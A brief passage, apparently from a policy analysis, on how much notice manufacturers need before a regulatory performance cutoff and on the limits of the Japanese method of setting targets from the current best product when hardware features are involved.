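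If manufacturers can comply by changing software, six months' notice may be enough, and the cutoff would keep 79% of its intended height. For hardware features, the Japanese method of announcing a target based on today's best product would work only with a large and uncertain allowance for growth.
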